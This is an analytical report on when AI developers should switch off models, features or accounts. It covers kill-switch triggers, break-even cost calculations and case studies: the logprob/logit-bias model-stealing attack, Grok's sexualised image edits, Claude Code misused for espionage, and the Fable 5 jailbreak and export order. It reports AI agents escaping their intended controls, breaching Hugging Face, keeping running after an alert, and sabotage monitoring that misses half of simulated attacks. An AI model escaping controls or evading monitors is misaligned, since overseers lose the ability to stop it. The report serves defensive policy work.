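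The authority to use a kill switch should depend on how much it shuts down. The engineer on duty might suspend any account or function alone, while shutting down a model that hospitals use might require a second person. Staff also need to know that they won't be punished for an honest mistake, or they will hesitate to use their authority.

Automatic triggers are justified when harm would happen before anyone could respond. For example, staff can do nothing useful once a user has read a model's instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. O'Brien and his co-authors therefore favour automatic filters for such outputs. They also recommend a manual trigger, because staff cannot predict every danger and set a threshold for it.

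A trigger's mistakes matter more when it restricts users more severely. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 20 of which belong to people planning serious misuse. An automatic system catches 18 of them but also flags one innocent account in a thousand. It flags about 1,018 accounts, and about 98% of them are innocent. It would be reasonable to delay answers to all the flagged accounts for a few seconds, but not to ban them all without human review. OpenAI's staged restrictions broadly follow this logic.

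Automatic systems also miss cases. Axios reports a test that ran Anthropic's monitoring for sabotage by its own models ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule that combines automatic alerts with human decisions. The rule covers internal training runs and evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. Monitoring pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

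The rule does not cover customers' traffic, but a developer could apply the same principle there. Its main strength is that responders pause the agent when they are in doubt. If they had to prove that something was wrong first, the agent could keep working all day while they argued about ambiguous evidence.

Whether 30 minutes is quick enough depends on the attack. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios. Half an hour would have been ample in that case. But an agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 180 in that time. The alert may also be slow, since OpenAI aims to issue it within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in its monitoring. Together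 the two periods could last an hour, far longer than the 30 seconds a well-designed flag needs to take effect.

People may also fail to act on an alert. *OpenAI pauses work on top AI models* (Arntz, 2026) described an OpenAI agent that got past internet restrictions and kept running after an alert. OpenAI's stated goal is now "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would remove the wait for a person to act, but attackers could exploit it in a public service. If a burst of apparent ransomware requests shut down a whole model, anyone who could fake such a burst could cut off every customer. It would be safer to let the automatic system pause only the agent or account involved, and leave the model-level switch to people.

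## When is switching off a feature worth it?

Switching off a feature is worth it when it prevents more harm than the outage causes. The amount of misuse it would stop is the hardest part to estimate, because some people will find another route to the same model or use a different model. If a developer can identify the people responsible, it is usually better to ban them and leave the feature running for everyone else.

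### Three withdrawals

In early 2024, Google and OpenAI restricted two API options that together exposed part of their models. A language model chooses each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. One option, logprobs, showed customers how probable the top few tokens were. The other, logit bias, let them raise or lower the score of any token. A customer could use logit bias to push a few tokens at a time into the list that logprobs showed, and so work out the score of every token in the vocabulary.

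The scores reveal information about the model because the model computes them from a much smaller set of numbers. The last layer of a typical model turns h internal numbers into a longer list of scores, where h might be 4,000 and the list might have 100,000 scores. However many lists a customer collects, at most h of them are independent, and the rest are combinations of those. Counting the independent lists gives h, the model's width, and the lists can also be used to reconstruct the last layer, up to a mathematical transformation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that reconstructing the last layers of two older OpenAI models cost under $20, and that finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 cost about $200.

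The researchers notified the companies in December 2023. According to the timeline on the website for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited customers' ability to use the two options together. Without that combination, the attack costs about ten times as much, so a $200 attack would now cost around $2,000, which a rival company could easily afford. But the researchers saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model. Since the flaw was doing no known harm, three months was a reasonable time to take to respond.

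X and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, had much less reason to wait. Around the new year of 2026, people used a new editing feature to undress women and children in photographs posted on X. By 3 January, Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. According to The Decoder, the New York Times estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. The Decoder also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which checked a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them apparently of children. The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample.

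On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made images for free. On X, the limit stopped only free users who asked Grok in public replies. TechSpot (2026) found that the editing tool still worked on the desktop site, and in X's app if the user pressed and held an image. If the rate of 8,300 an hour was steady, Grok made about 1.2 million more of these images in the six days between the acknowledgement and this first, partial restriction.

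X announced a broader restriction on 14 January, PBS reported. It said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images where they are illegal. The next afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit an image by clicking on it and choosing the edit button.

Nine Reuters journalists tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The samples are too small to show that Grok had become stricter between the two tests. The journalists also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same volume,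 so the switch worked where X applied it.

In the third case, Anthropic cut off users without switching off the product. In mid-September 2025 it detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding agent Claude Code to break into organisations. The group targeted about 30 and got into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in mainly to approve the next stage. The operators had claimed to work for security firms and split each attack into tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic eventually detected them because their activity was sustained.

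Anthropic banned the accounts over about ten days, as it identified them. Suppose an attacker has ten accounts and staff find one at the end of each day. If staff ban each account when they find it, the attacker gets 55 account-days of use, compared with 100 if they wait and ban all ten at the end of day ten. But the first ban warns the attacker. If he replaces each lost account the next morning, the early bans achieve almost nothing, and staff have to look for the replacements.

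| | API options, 2024 | Grok image editing, 2026 | Espionage accounts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Private report from researchers | Mass public misuse | Anthropic's own detection |
| Time to act | About three months after the report | 9 days from the surge to the first limit, 14 to the second | Bans over about ten days after detection |
| What the company cut | Combined use of two options | Free image tools in replies on X, then revealing edits of real people by the Grok account | The attackers' accounts |
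| What stayed reachable | Each option separately, and a costlier attack | The Grok chatbot and other editing routes | Claude for other customers, and other companies' models for the attackers |
| How service returned | It didn't, because this was a redesign and not a pause | Subscribers kept the image tools throughout | Other customers never lost it |

No company in the three cases turned a feature off for everyone and later restored it, so the cases offer little evidence about restoring service. Switching off a feature also cannot undo harm already done. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even when X removed a post, its image stayed available at a direct web address. Anthropic found evidence that the spies had passed their access to victims' networks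 to other teams, who could have kept using it without Claude. So X also had to delete images, and Anthropic had to warn the victims.

### A break-even calculation

A developer can compare costs and benefits with four quantities. Let h be the harm that misuse causes per hour, f the share of that harm that the switch prevents, c the cost of the outage per hour, and K the fixed cost of shutting the feature off and restoring it, such as staff time and testing. Shutting it off for T hours pays when

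f·h·T > c·T + K.

If f·h is greater than c, the shutdown is worth it only if T exceeds K ÷ (f·h − c). If f·h is no greater than c, the shutdown is never worth it, however long it lasts.

In an invented example, h is $10,000, f is 0.4, c is $3,000 and K is $50,000. Switching the feature off prevents $4,000 of harm an hour and costs $3,000 an hour, so it saves a net $1,000 an hour and takes 50 hours to recover the fixed cost. T is roughly the time engineers need to repair the flaw, since the misuse would otherwise continue until then. If they expect to finish in 24 hours, switching the feature off loses $26,000, and the developer would do better to leave it on and work quickly. If they expect to need a week, switching it off gains $118,000.

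Small changes in f make a big difference.

| Share of harm prevented (f) | Net saving per hour | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $0 | Never |
| 0.35 | $500 | 100 hours |
| 0.40 | $1,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.60 | $3,000 | 17 hours |
| 0.80 | $5,000 | 10 hours |

Staff would struggle to tell 0.35 from 0.40 during an incident, yet the break-even time doubles between those two values. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out bad options than for deciding close cases.

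A shutdown should also be compared with the alternatives, such as banning the accounts the developer has linked to the misuse. If bans would prevent only 30% of the harm, but cost $5,000 to carry out and $100 an hour in wrongly banned customers, they would break even in under two hours. Over 100 hours, the bans would produce a net gain of $285,000, compared with $50,000 for the feature shutdown, even though the shutdown would prevent more harm. If the developer has already made the bans, and shutting off the feature would raise the total harm prevented from 30% to 40%, the shutdown would add $1,000 of benefit an hour at a cost of $3,000 an hour.

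This is why bans suited the espionage case. Anthropic could find the accounts, and turning off Claude Code would have cut off every programmer who used it. With Grok, bans were a poor fit because the misuse came from a crowd of ordinary users, and their requests were easy to describe. A block on undressing real people would have affected legitimate users very little, so X could have justified it within hours even on a low estimate of the harm. In the API case, the loss to legitimate users was modest and h was very low.

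A calculation in money leaves out much of the harm. There is no agreed price for the humiliation of a woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself online, and a developer that counts only lawsuits and refunds will greatly underestimate it. The people harmed are also often not customers, so their losses don't appear in the developer's accounts.

Rare catastrophes are a worse problem for the formula. Suppose a jailbreak creates a one-in-a-million chance each hour that somebody causes $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 an hour, ten times the h in the example. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected harm is $1,000 an hour. Nobody can measure such small probabilities during an incident, so the result depends on a guess. The formula also treats an outage that everyone recovers from as equivalent to a small chance of mass death when the average harm is the same, and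 many people would reject that.

For the gravest dangers, a developer should decide beforehand what evidence will trigger a shutdown, and not reweigh the decision when that evidence appears. A confirmed universal jailbreak for biological weapons is an obvious candidate. Outages call for the same caution, because shutting off a model that a hospital depends on could also kill people, and averaging the harm per hour would obscure that risk too.

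### Where do blocked users go?

In the example, f could be 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) if the switch blocks 80% of the misuse on the service and half of the people it blocks do the same harm elsewhere. The developer can block more of the misuse by closing other routes to the feature, but it has much less control over how many people do the same harm elsewhere.

X's switch did badly on the first. The people it blocked didn't need to leave, because they could still do what they wanted on X's website and in the Grok chatbot. Leaving might have been harder, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused when Reuters tried the same or nearly the same prompts, according to the Irish Examiner. Determined users could have looked for tools with weaker safeguards, but many of those who joined in because the feature was one click away would probably have stopped. If X had applied the block to all of its products,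 it could have had an unusually high f.

Hackers have more alternatives. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a November post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through a break-in. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that such attacks had risen since September. The NCSC thinks the attacks have become cheaper largely because the frameworks are widely available and attackers can combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

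Resellers sell access to hosted models, so one account may carry requests from many people. Banning that account interrupts all of them, but only until the reseller opens another. Disabling a feature is much more effective against resellers and new accounts, because requests for that feature fail whichever account they come from. Both measures are less effective when users can switch to a rival service or an open-weight model.

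Open-weight models are close substitutes for hosted ones on some tasks. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, with leading Anthropic and OpenAI models that were about two months old or less. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that by July, open-weight models were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading hosted models, and underground markets were selling jailbroken models.

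So f depends on the task. Stopping a model from scanning networks for known vulnerabilities prevents little, because existing tools can already do this, but f is higher if the model finds vulnerabilities that no open model can find. The draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks similarly gives its lowest grade to anything existing tools can do.

The NCSC's evidence shows that attackers have other options, but nobody appears to have measured how many switch to them after a shutdown. Switching also takes effort, because an attacker has to set up a new model, adapt their tools to it and perhaps accept worse results. Even a few days' delay can help if defenders use it to patch their systems. The NCSC says that the attackers are exploiting old weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so patching may do more to stop them than any kill switch at an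 AI company.

Attackers find alternatives gradually, so a shutdown can be worth starting but not worth continuing. If the invented costs stay the same but f starts at 0.8 and halves every 24 hours, the switch at first prevents $8,000 of harm an hour. After about 34 hours, it prevents less than the $3,000 an hour it costs. Restoring the feature then gives a net benefit of about $21,000, while waiting until 72 hours gives a net loss of about $24,000. Staff should therefore repeat the calculation at set times, leaving out any fixed cost already paid. The developer may still want to keep a very dangerous function off, but it should have a better reason than that switching it off was right at first.

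The restriction on API outputs shows how displacement can happen within a product. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found much the same weakness and estimated GPT-3.5's width at about 4,096. OpenAI had asked the other team not to publish that number. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) showed that even an API that returns only tokens can leak some information about the scores, because of how computers round numbers.

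### What customers and defenders lose

Switching off a feature hurts customers even when none of them has done anything wrong. An insurer, for example, might use a model to sort claims into "approve" and "refer", with logit bias to restrict the model to those two words and logprobs to measure its confidence. After a restriction like the one in 2024, the insurer would have to give up one of these or rebuild the product. Finlayson and colleagues add that outsiders can use the same outputs to check whether a company has quietly changed its model. They preferred to see the leak as a feature that companies might choose to keep.

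The developer can reduce such losses by removing only part of a feature. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* suggests replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack but preserve some of the option's uses. It also considers adding random noise to the scores, which would make them less useful to everybody, and limiting the number of biased requests per prompt, which would require the developer to track all users' queries. Blocking only the combined use of logit bias and scores was a fair compromise for a low-stakes flaw.

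In an urgent shutdown, the insurer could send every claim to a human instead, if it still had enough trained staff. Early notice also helps, but attackers can learn from a public notice which function to exploit before it disappears. The developer can privately warn critical customers a few hours ahead if the misuse is slow, but should switch the feature off first and explain afterwards if it is fast.

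Switching off a feature used for security may stop work that prevents harm. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign, so a ban on all cyber work would have slowed their response. A broad shutdown can also take the best tool away from defenders while leaving attackers with one nearly as good, because attackers can turn to a weaker model or a reseller. A hospital's security team probably can't replace its access by buying from criminals.

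The benefit to defenders is less certain than this suggests. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC who co-wrote its post, thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are still immature. If so, blocking everybody could do more good than harm when attackers have no close substitute, which is when f is high.

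The main remedy is to keep the function on for approved defenders. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, reports that OpenAI gives organisations, including British banks, access to a specialist model called GPT-5.5 Cyber. But banks are easy to check and already have large security teams. ICAEW also reports that criminals continue to target schools and healthcare organisations heavily. These organisations may have nobody to apply for access. Developers could reach them by approving the security firms and public agencies that protect them.

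A developer who keeps an approved list also has to stop attackers from getting onto it. The spies in 2025 claimed to be security professionals, and Claude had no reliable way to check. The developer should verify each organisation outside the conversation and keep monitoring what it does.

### Why would a developer delay?

A developer usually bears a larger share of a shutdown's cost than of the harm it prevents. In the first invented example, a 100-hour shutdown prevents $400,000 of harm and costs $300,000 in lost service plus a fixed $50,000, so society gains $50,000. Suppose the developer would bear 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation, but a third of the lost service and all of the fixed cost. The shutdown would then save it $40,000 and cost it $150,000. The developer would have to bear 37.5% of the harm to break even.

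O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks among the reasons a company might hesitate to switch off a feature, and warn that a cautious company may fall behind less careful rivals. A customer who moves to a competitor during a week's outage may not come back. People misusing the feature may also move to a competitor, in which case the company has lost money and prevented little misuse.

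If several developers disable a function on the same day, as they might for a shared jailbreak, customers have less reason to leave and attackers have fewer places to go, so the cost falls and f rises. O'Brien et al. recommend that developers, policymakers and standards bodies work out a common approach to such incidents. Joint action would not stop attackers from using open-weight models.

X's first restriction, a subscription requirement, shows how a commercial interest can influence the choice of remedy. The requirement makes users easier to trace because they have given payment details. But it also gives people who want the misused feature a reason to subscribe, and it doesn't stop a paying user from undressing someone in a photograph. Nolan (2026) reported that the limit followed widespread condemnation, after researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised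 images an hour. Such reports should have led X to block the images themselves, but it didn't announce a block until five days after the first restriction. No public evidence shows how X weighed these options, so revenue may not have been the reason it chose a subscription requirement first.

Penalties can make a developer bear more of the harm, but they arrive slowly. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after the flood of images. A distant, uncertain fine has little influence on an engineer deciding at midnight whether to turn off a popular function, but it has more on the executives who decide in advance what she is allowed to do.

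O'Brien and his co-authors want each developer to have a dedicated response team with specific thresholds for acting, modelled on the security teams that monitor companies' networks around the clock. The team should not answer to the people responsible for sales. If the threshold for an image tool is 100 confirmed sexualised images of real people in an hour, staff can act as soon as it is reached, and anyone who wants to keep the tool running has to explain why. The company could also publish when it received the first credible report, when it acted and which routes it left open. Outsiders had to piece together that record for Grok by testing it themselves.

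## How did one jailbreak report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Fable 5 went offline because the US government responded to a jailbreak report by barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found the jailbreak, and the public evidence suggests it was minor. Officials say they acted because Anthropic would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model. People close to the company deny this.

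### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work.

Anthropic already had a poor relationship with the government. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had also lost trust in the company over Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms firm, of having ties to China.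 The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Officials still let the release go ahead. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters' Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved it. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* said only that Anthropic notified the government of the release several times and the government did not object.

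The table gives the events of the next Thursday and Friday in Eastern Time.

| Time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentions the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encourage him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he does so the same day. | Two people familiar with Amazon |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | Amazon shares its report with officials. At least five other companies also call. | Axios' sources |
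| Early on Friday 12 June | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. | An administration official |
| 1 p.m. | Officials tell Anthropic by phone that it has 90 minutes to take both models down. | A source at Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive. | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access. | Axios |

The accounts of Friday morning are hard to reconcile. If officials had been asking since early that day, Anthropic had several hours to respond before the deadline, but its source says the company had received no warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier calls were about the jailbreak and nobody mentioned national security until 1 p.m.

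Users kept their access for more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived, and the reason for the delay is unclear. After learning that export controls were coming, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues did argue to officials that the jailbreak was simple and possible with other models.

### Why did an order about foreign nationals affect everyone?

A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either of Anthropic's models. It did not order Anthropic to switch them off for Americans. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's account, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia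 would obtain the models, according to Freifeld. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The order applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the US may legally count as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian nurse working in Ohio would therefore need a licence to use Fable 5, as would a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices.

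To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone using the model, and it had no reliable way to check this in real time. A payment card or an internet address may show roughly where somebody is, but not their citizenship. The API made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that restrictions of this kind can also cover internal tools and autonomous agents that pass people's requests to a model. If an Ohio hospital sent questions from 2,000 staff through one API account, Anthropic would see a single American customer, but one foreign doctor among those staff would put Anthropic in breach.

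Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, to be certain of excluding every foreign national. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, so customers could use those instead.

Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites government opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies had taken to mean that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Anthropic complied before arguing against the order, which was prudent given the penalties.

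Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the model's licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The approved partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 was safer but stayed offline, probably because it was open to the public and the government could not approve its users one by one. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

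### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, something its safeguards should have prevented. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work.

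Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but two outside experts broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and that they had to do several steps by hand. She considers the model's behaviour ordinary help for defenders, not a bypass. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs. According to GeekWire, he thought this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

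This is good evidence that the report's results gave attackers nothing new. But the researchers used known and planted flaws, so their tests could not establish whether the technique would get Fable 5 to find serious flaws that no other model can find. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. That would be far more alarming, but no published test supports it.

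Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic had set its classifiers. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, so Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got the model to answer only requests within this margin, not the dangerous ones the classifiers exist to block.

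An outsider can't easily see that difference, because in both cases the model complied when it was supposed to refuse. A larger margin makes dangerous requests harder to get through, but it also creates more harmless cases that people can report as jailbreaks. When Anthropic dismissed a hacker's separate claim that week, it told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk work. This definition is reasonable for ranking reports, but a company that keeps saying reported jailbreaks aren't real can sound as though it isn't listening.

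### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly issued the order after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the report as isolated.

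The officials have a point. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards, so it should have expected a report of a hole in those safeguards to cause alarm. A voluntary pause of a day or two, while independent testers repeated the attack, would also have disrupted customers much less than 19 days without the model.

People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything, and say that the first call with officials included no details. Anthropic also objected on principle, arguing that if each narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release a new model. It had said at the launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them, and it relied on monitoring to catch attackers who used one.

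The complaint about missing details is only partly convincing. By Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order and found that other models could match the results. But if the deadline was really 90 minutes, the demand to fix the flaw was unrealistic, since the repair eventually took about two weeks. In practice, Anthropic could only withdraw the model or block much more than the reported behaviour.

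Officials may have had reasons for urgency that they didn't share. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on a risk evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments were the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, and that the order had not gone through a multi-agency review. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the original and the repaired safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Officials could still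 have decided that even strong safeguards were not enough for such a capable model, but then Amazon's jailbreak was a weak reason to act when they did.

### Did Amazon tell Anthropic first?

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic heard from Amazon before officials did. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", then describe Jassy's calls to officials. This order suggests that Anthropic heard first, but they give no date or time for the notice. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune on 15 June, three days before their article, that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested the model.

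By Moussouris's account, Anthropic had already sent her a copy of the report when it received the order on Friday. Her account doesn't establish whether Anthropic had the report before Jassy spoke to officials on Thursday. Even if Anthropic did have it by then, it had very little time to respond, because Fable 5 had been public for only two days.

Amazon's public statement leaves the question open. "It's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks," a spokesperson said, adding that Amazon does not share details of such discussions. This is consistent with a Politico report, cited by Nolan, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon could hardly have kept its finding from officials, but it could still have told them what it had told Anthropic and when, and how other models performed on the same tests.

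Amazon's motives are also unclear. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. The government then restricted only Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

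### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The repair also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she writes that it did. Blocked work goes to the weaker Opus 4.8, most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, and attackers can still use open-weight and foreign models. She also thinks other US developers will now make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid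 similar orders.

Anthropic's comparison weakens part of her argument. Opus 4.8 could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report, so defenders who fall back to it for similar tasks lose little. They lose more when the classifier wrongly blocks a difficult task that only Fable 5 could do well.

The same comparison also raises doubts about how much the repair achieved. If Opus 4.8 can do the work in the report without a jailbreak, an attacker whose request is sent to Opus 4.8 may get much the same answer. The new classifier may still prevent people from extending the technique to harder targets, where Fable 5 is better than other models, but neither Amazon's report nor Anthropic's comparison tested whether it does.

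Anthropic later reduced the false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that new versions of Fable and Mythos, released in September, trigger the safeguards less often, and that medical and biology questions would lead to 85% fewer interventions. That figure does not show how many of the coding requests blocked since June now get through.

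### What could have changed the outcome?

A shared severity scale could have helped on Thursday, when Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent. A treasury secretary can't be expected to judge from a phone call whether a bypass is trivial or catastrophic. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the finding would get the lowest grade on the company's draft scale, because an attacker could get the same results elsewhere.

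Officials who already distrusted Anthropic would probably not have accepted a grade it gave itself. They would have needed somebody they trusted, perhaps CAISI, to run the same code through several models. Anthropic had made a first comparison by Friday evening, so a government team could probably have done one over the weekend. The obstacle was that nobody had agreed beforehand to wait for such a test.

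A narrower switch could have helped on Friday afternoon. Fable 5 already sent some cyber requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have temporarily sent all software security requests there, or even all coding requests. This would have annoyed many programmers, but it would have contained the reported behaviour and left Fable 5 available for everything else. Officials might have refused this option, since they reportedly wanted both models taken down completely.

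The order that arrived at 5:21 p.m. restricted who could use the models for any purpose, so blocking cyber work was no longer enough. Anthropic now needed a list of verified users and the government's permission to keep serving them, which is how the exemption of 26 June worked. If Anthropic and the government had prepared such a list earlier, the organisations that defend power grids and banks might not have lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

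Named technical contacts at Anthropic and in the government, available at all hours, could have helped from the start. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Agreed contacts would have avoided this dispute. Amazon could also have sent both contacts the same report at the same time, so that the first official to hear of it could test it.

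The two sides could also have agreed on an outside reviewer, since an expert one side chooses during a dispute is unlikely to persuade the other. Anthropic chose Moussouris, who was well qualified and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that the choice may have made matters worse, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat".

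The most promising of these measures seems to be an agreed contact backed by a team that could test the report quickly. It would have given officials an independent assessment of the report before they had to choose between trusting Anthropic and shutting the model down. It might still have failed, since some officials wanted export controls before Amazon had tested anything.

### Has Anthropic kept its promises to the government?

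On 30 June, Anthropic made four commitments. It would give designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quickly notify officials of patterns of misuse and significant jailbreaks, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Anthropic also said that officials would see its reports on attackers before the public did.

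Anthropic had to agree to some of this to get the models back. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, also of Reuters, saw the letter in which Lutnick lifted the controls. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of any malicious activity and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. DW adds that the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

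"Any malicious activity" is very broad. Anthropic probably receives many malicious requests every day, most of them trivial, and officials could not usefully read about each one. Anthropic's own wording, "significant" jailbreaks, is more practical but lets the company decide what is significant. Severity grades could settle this if, for instance, Anthropic had to notify officials of anything graded High or above.

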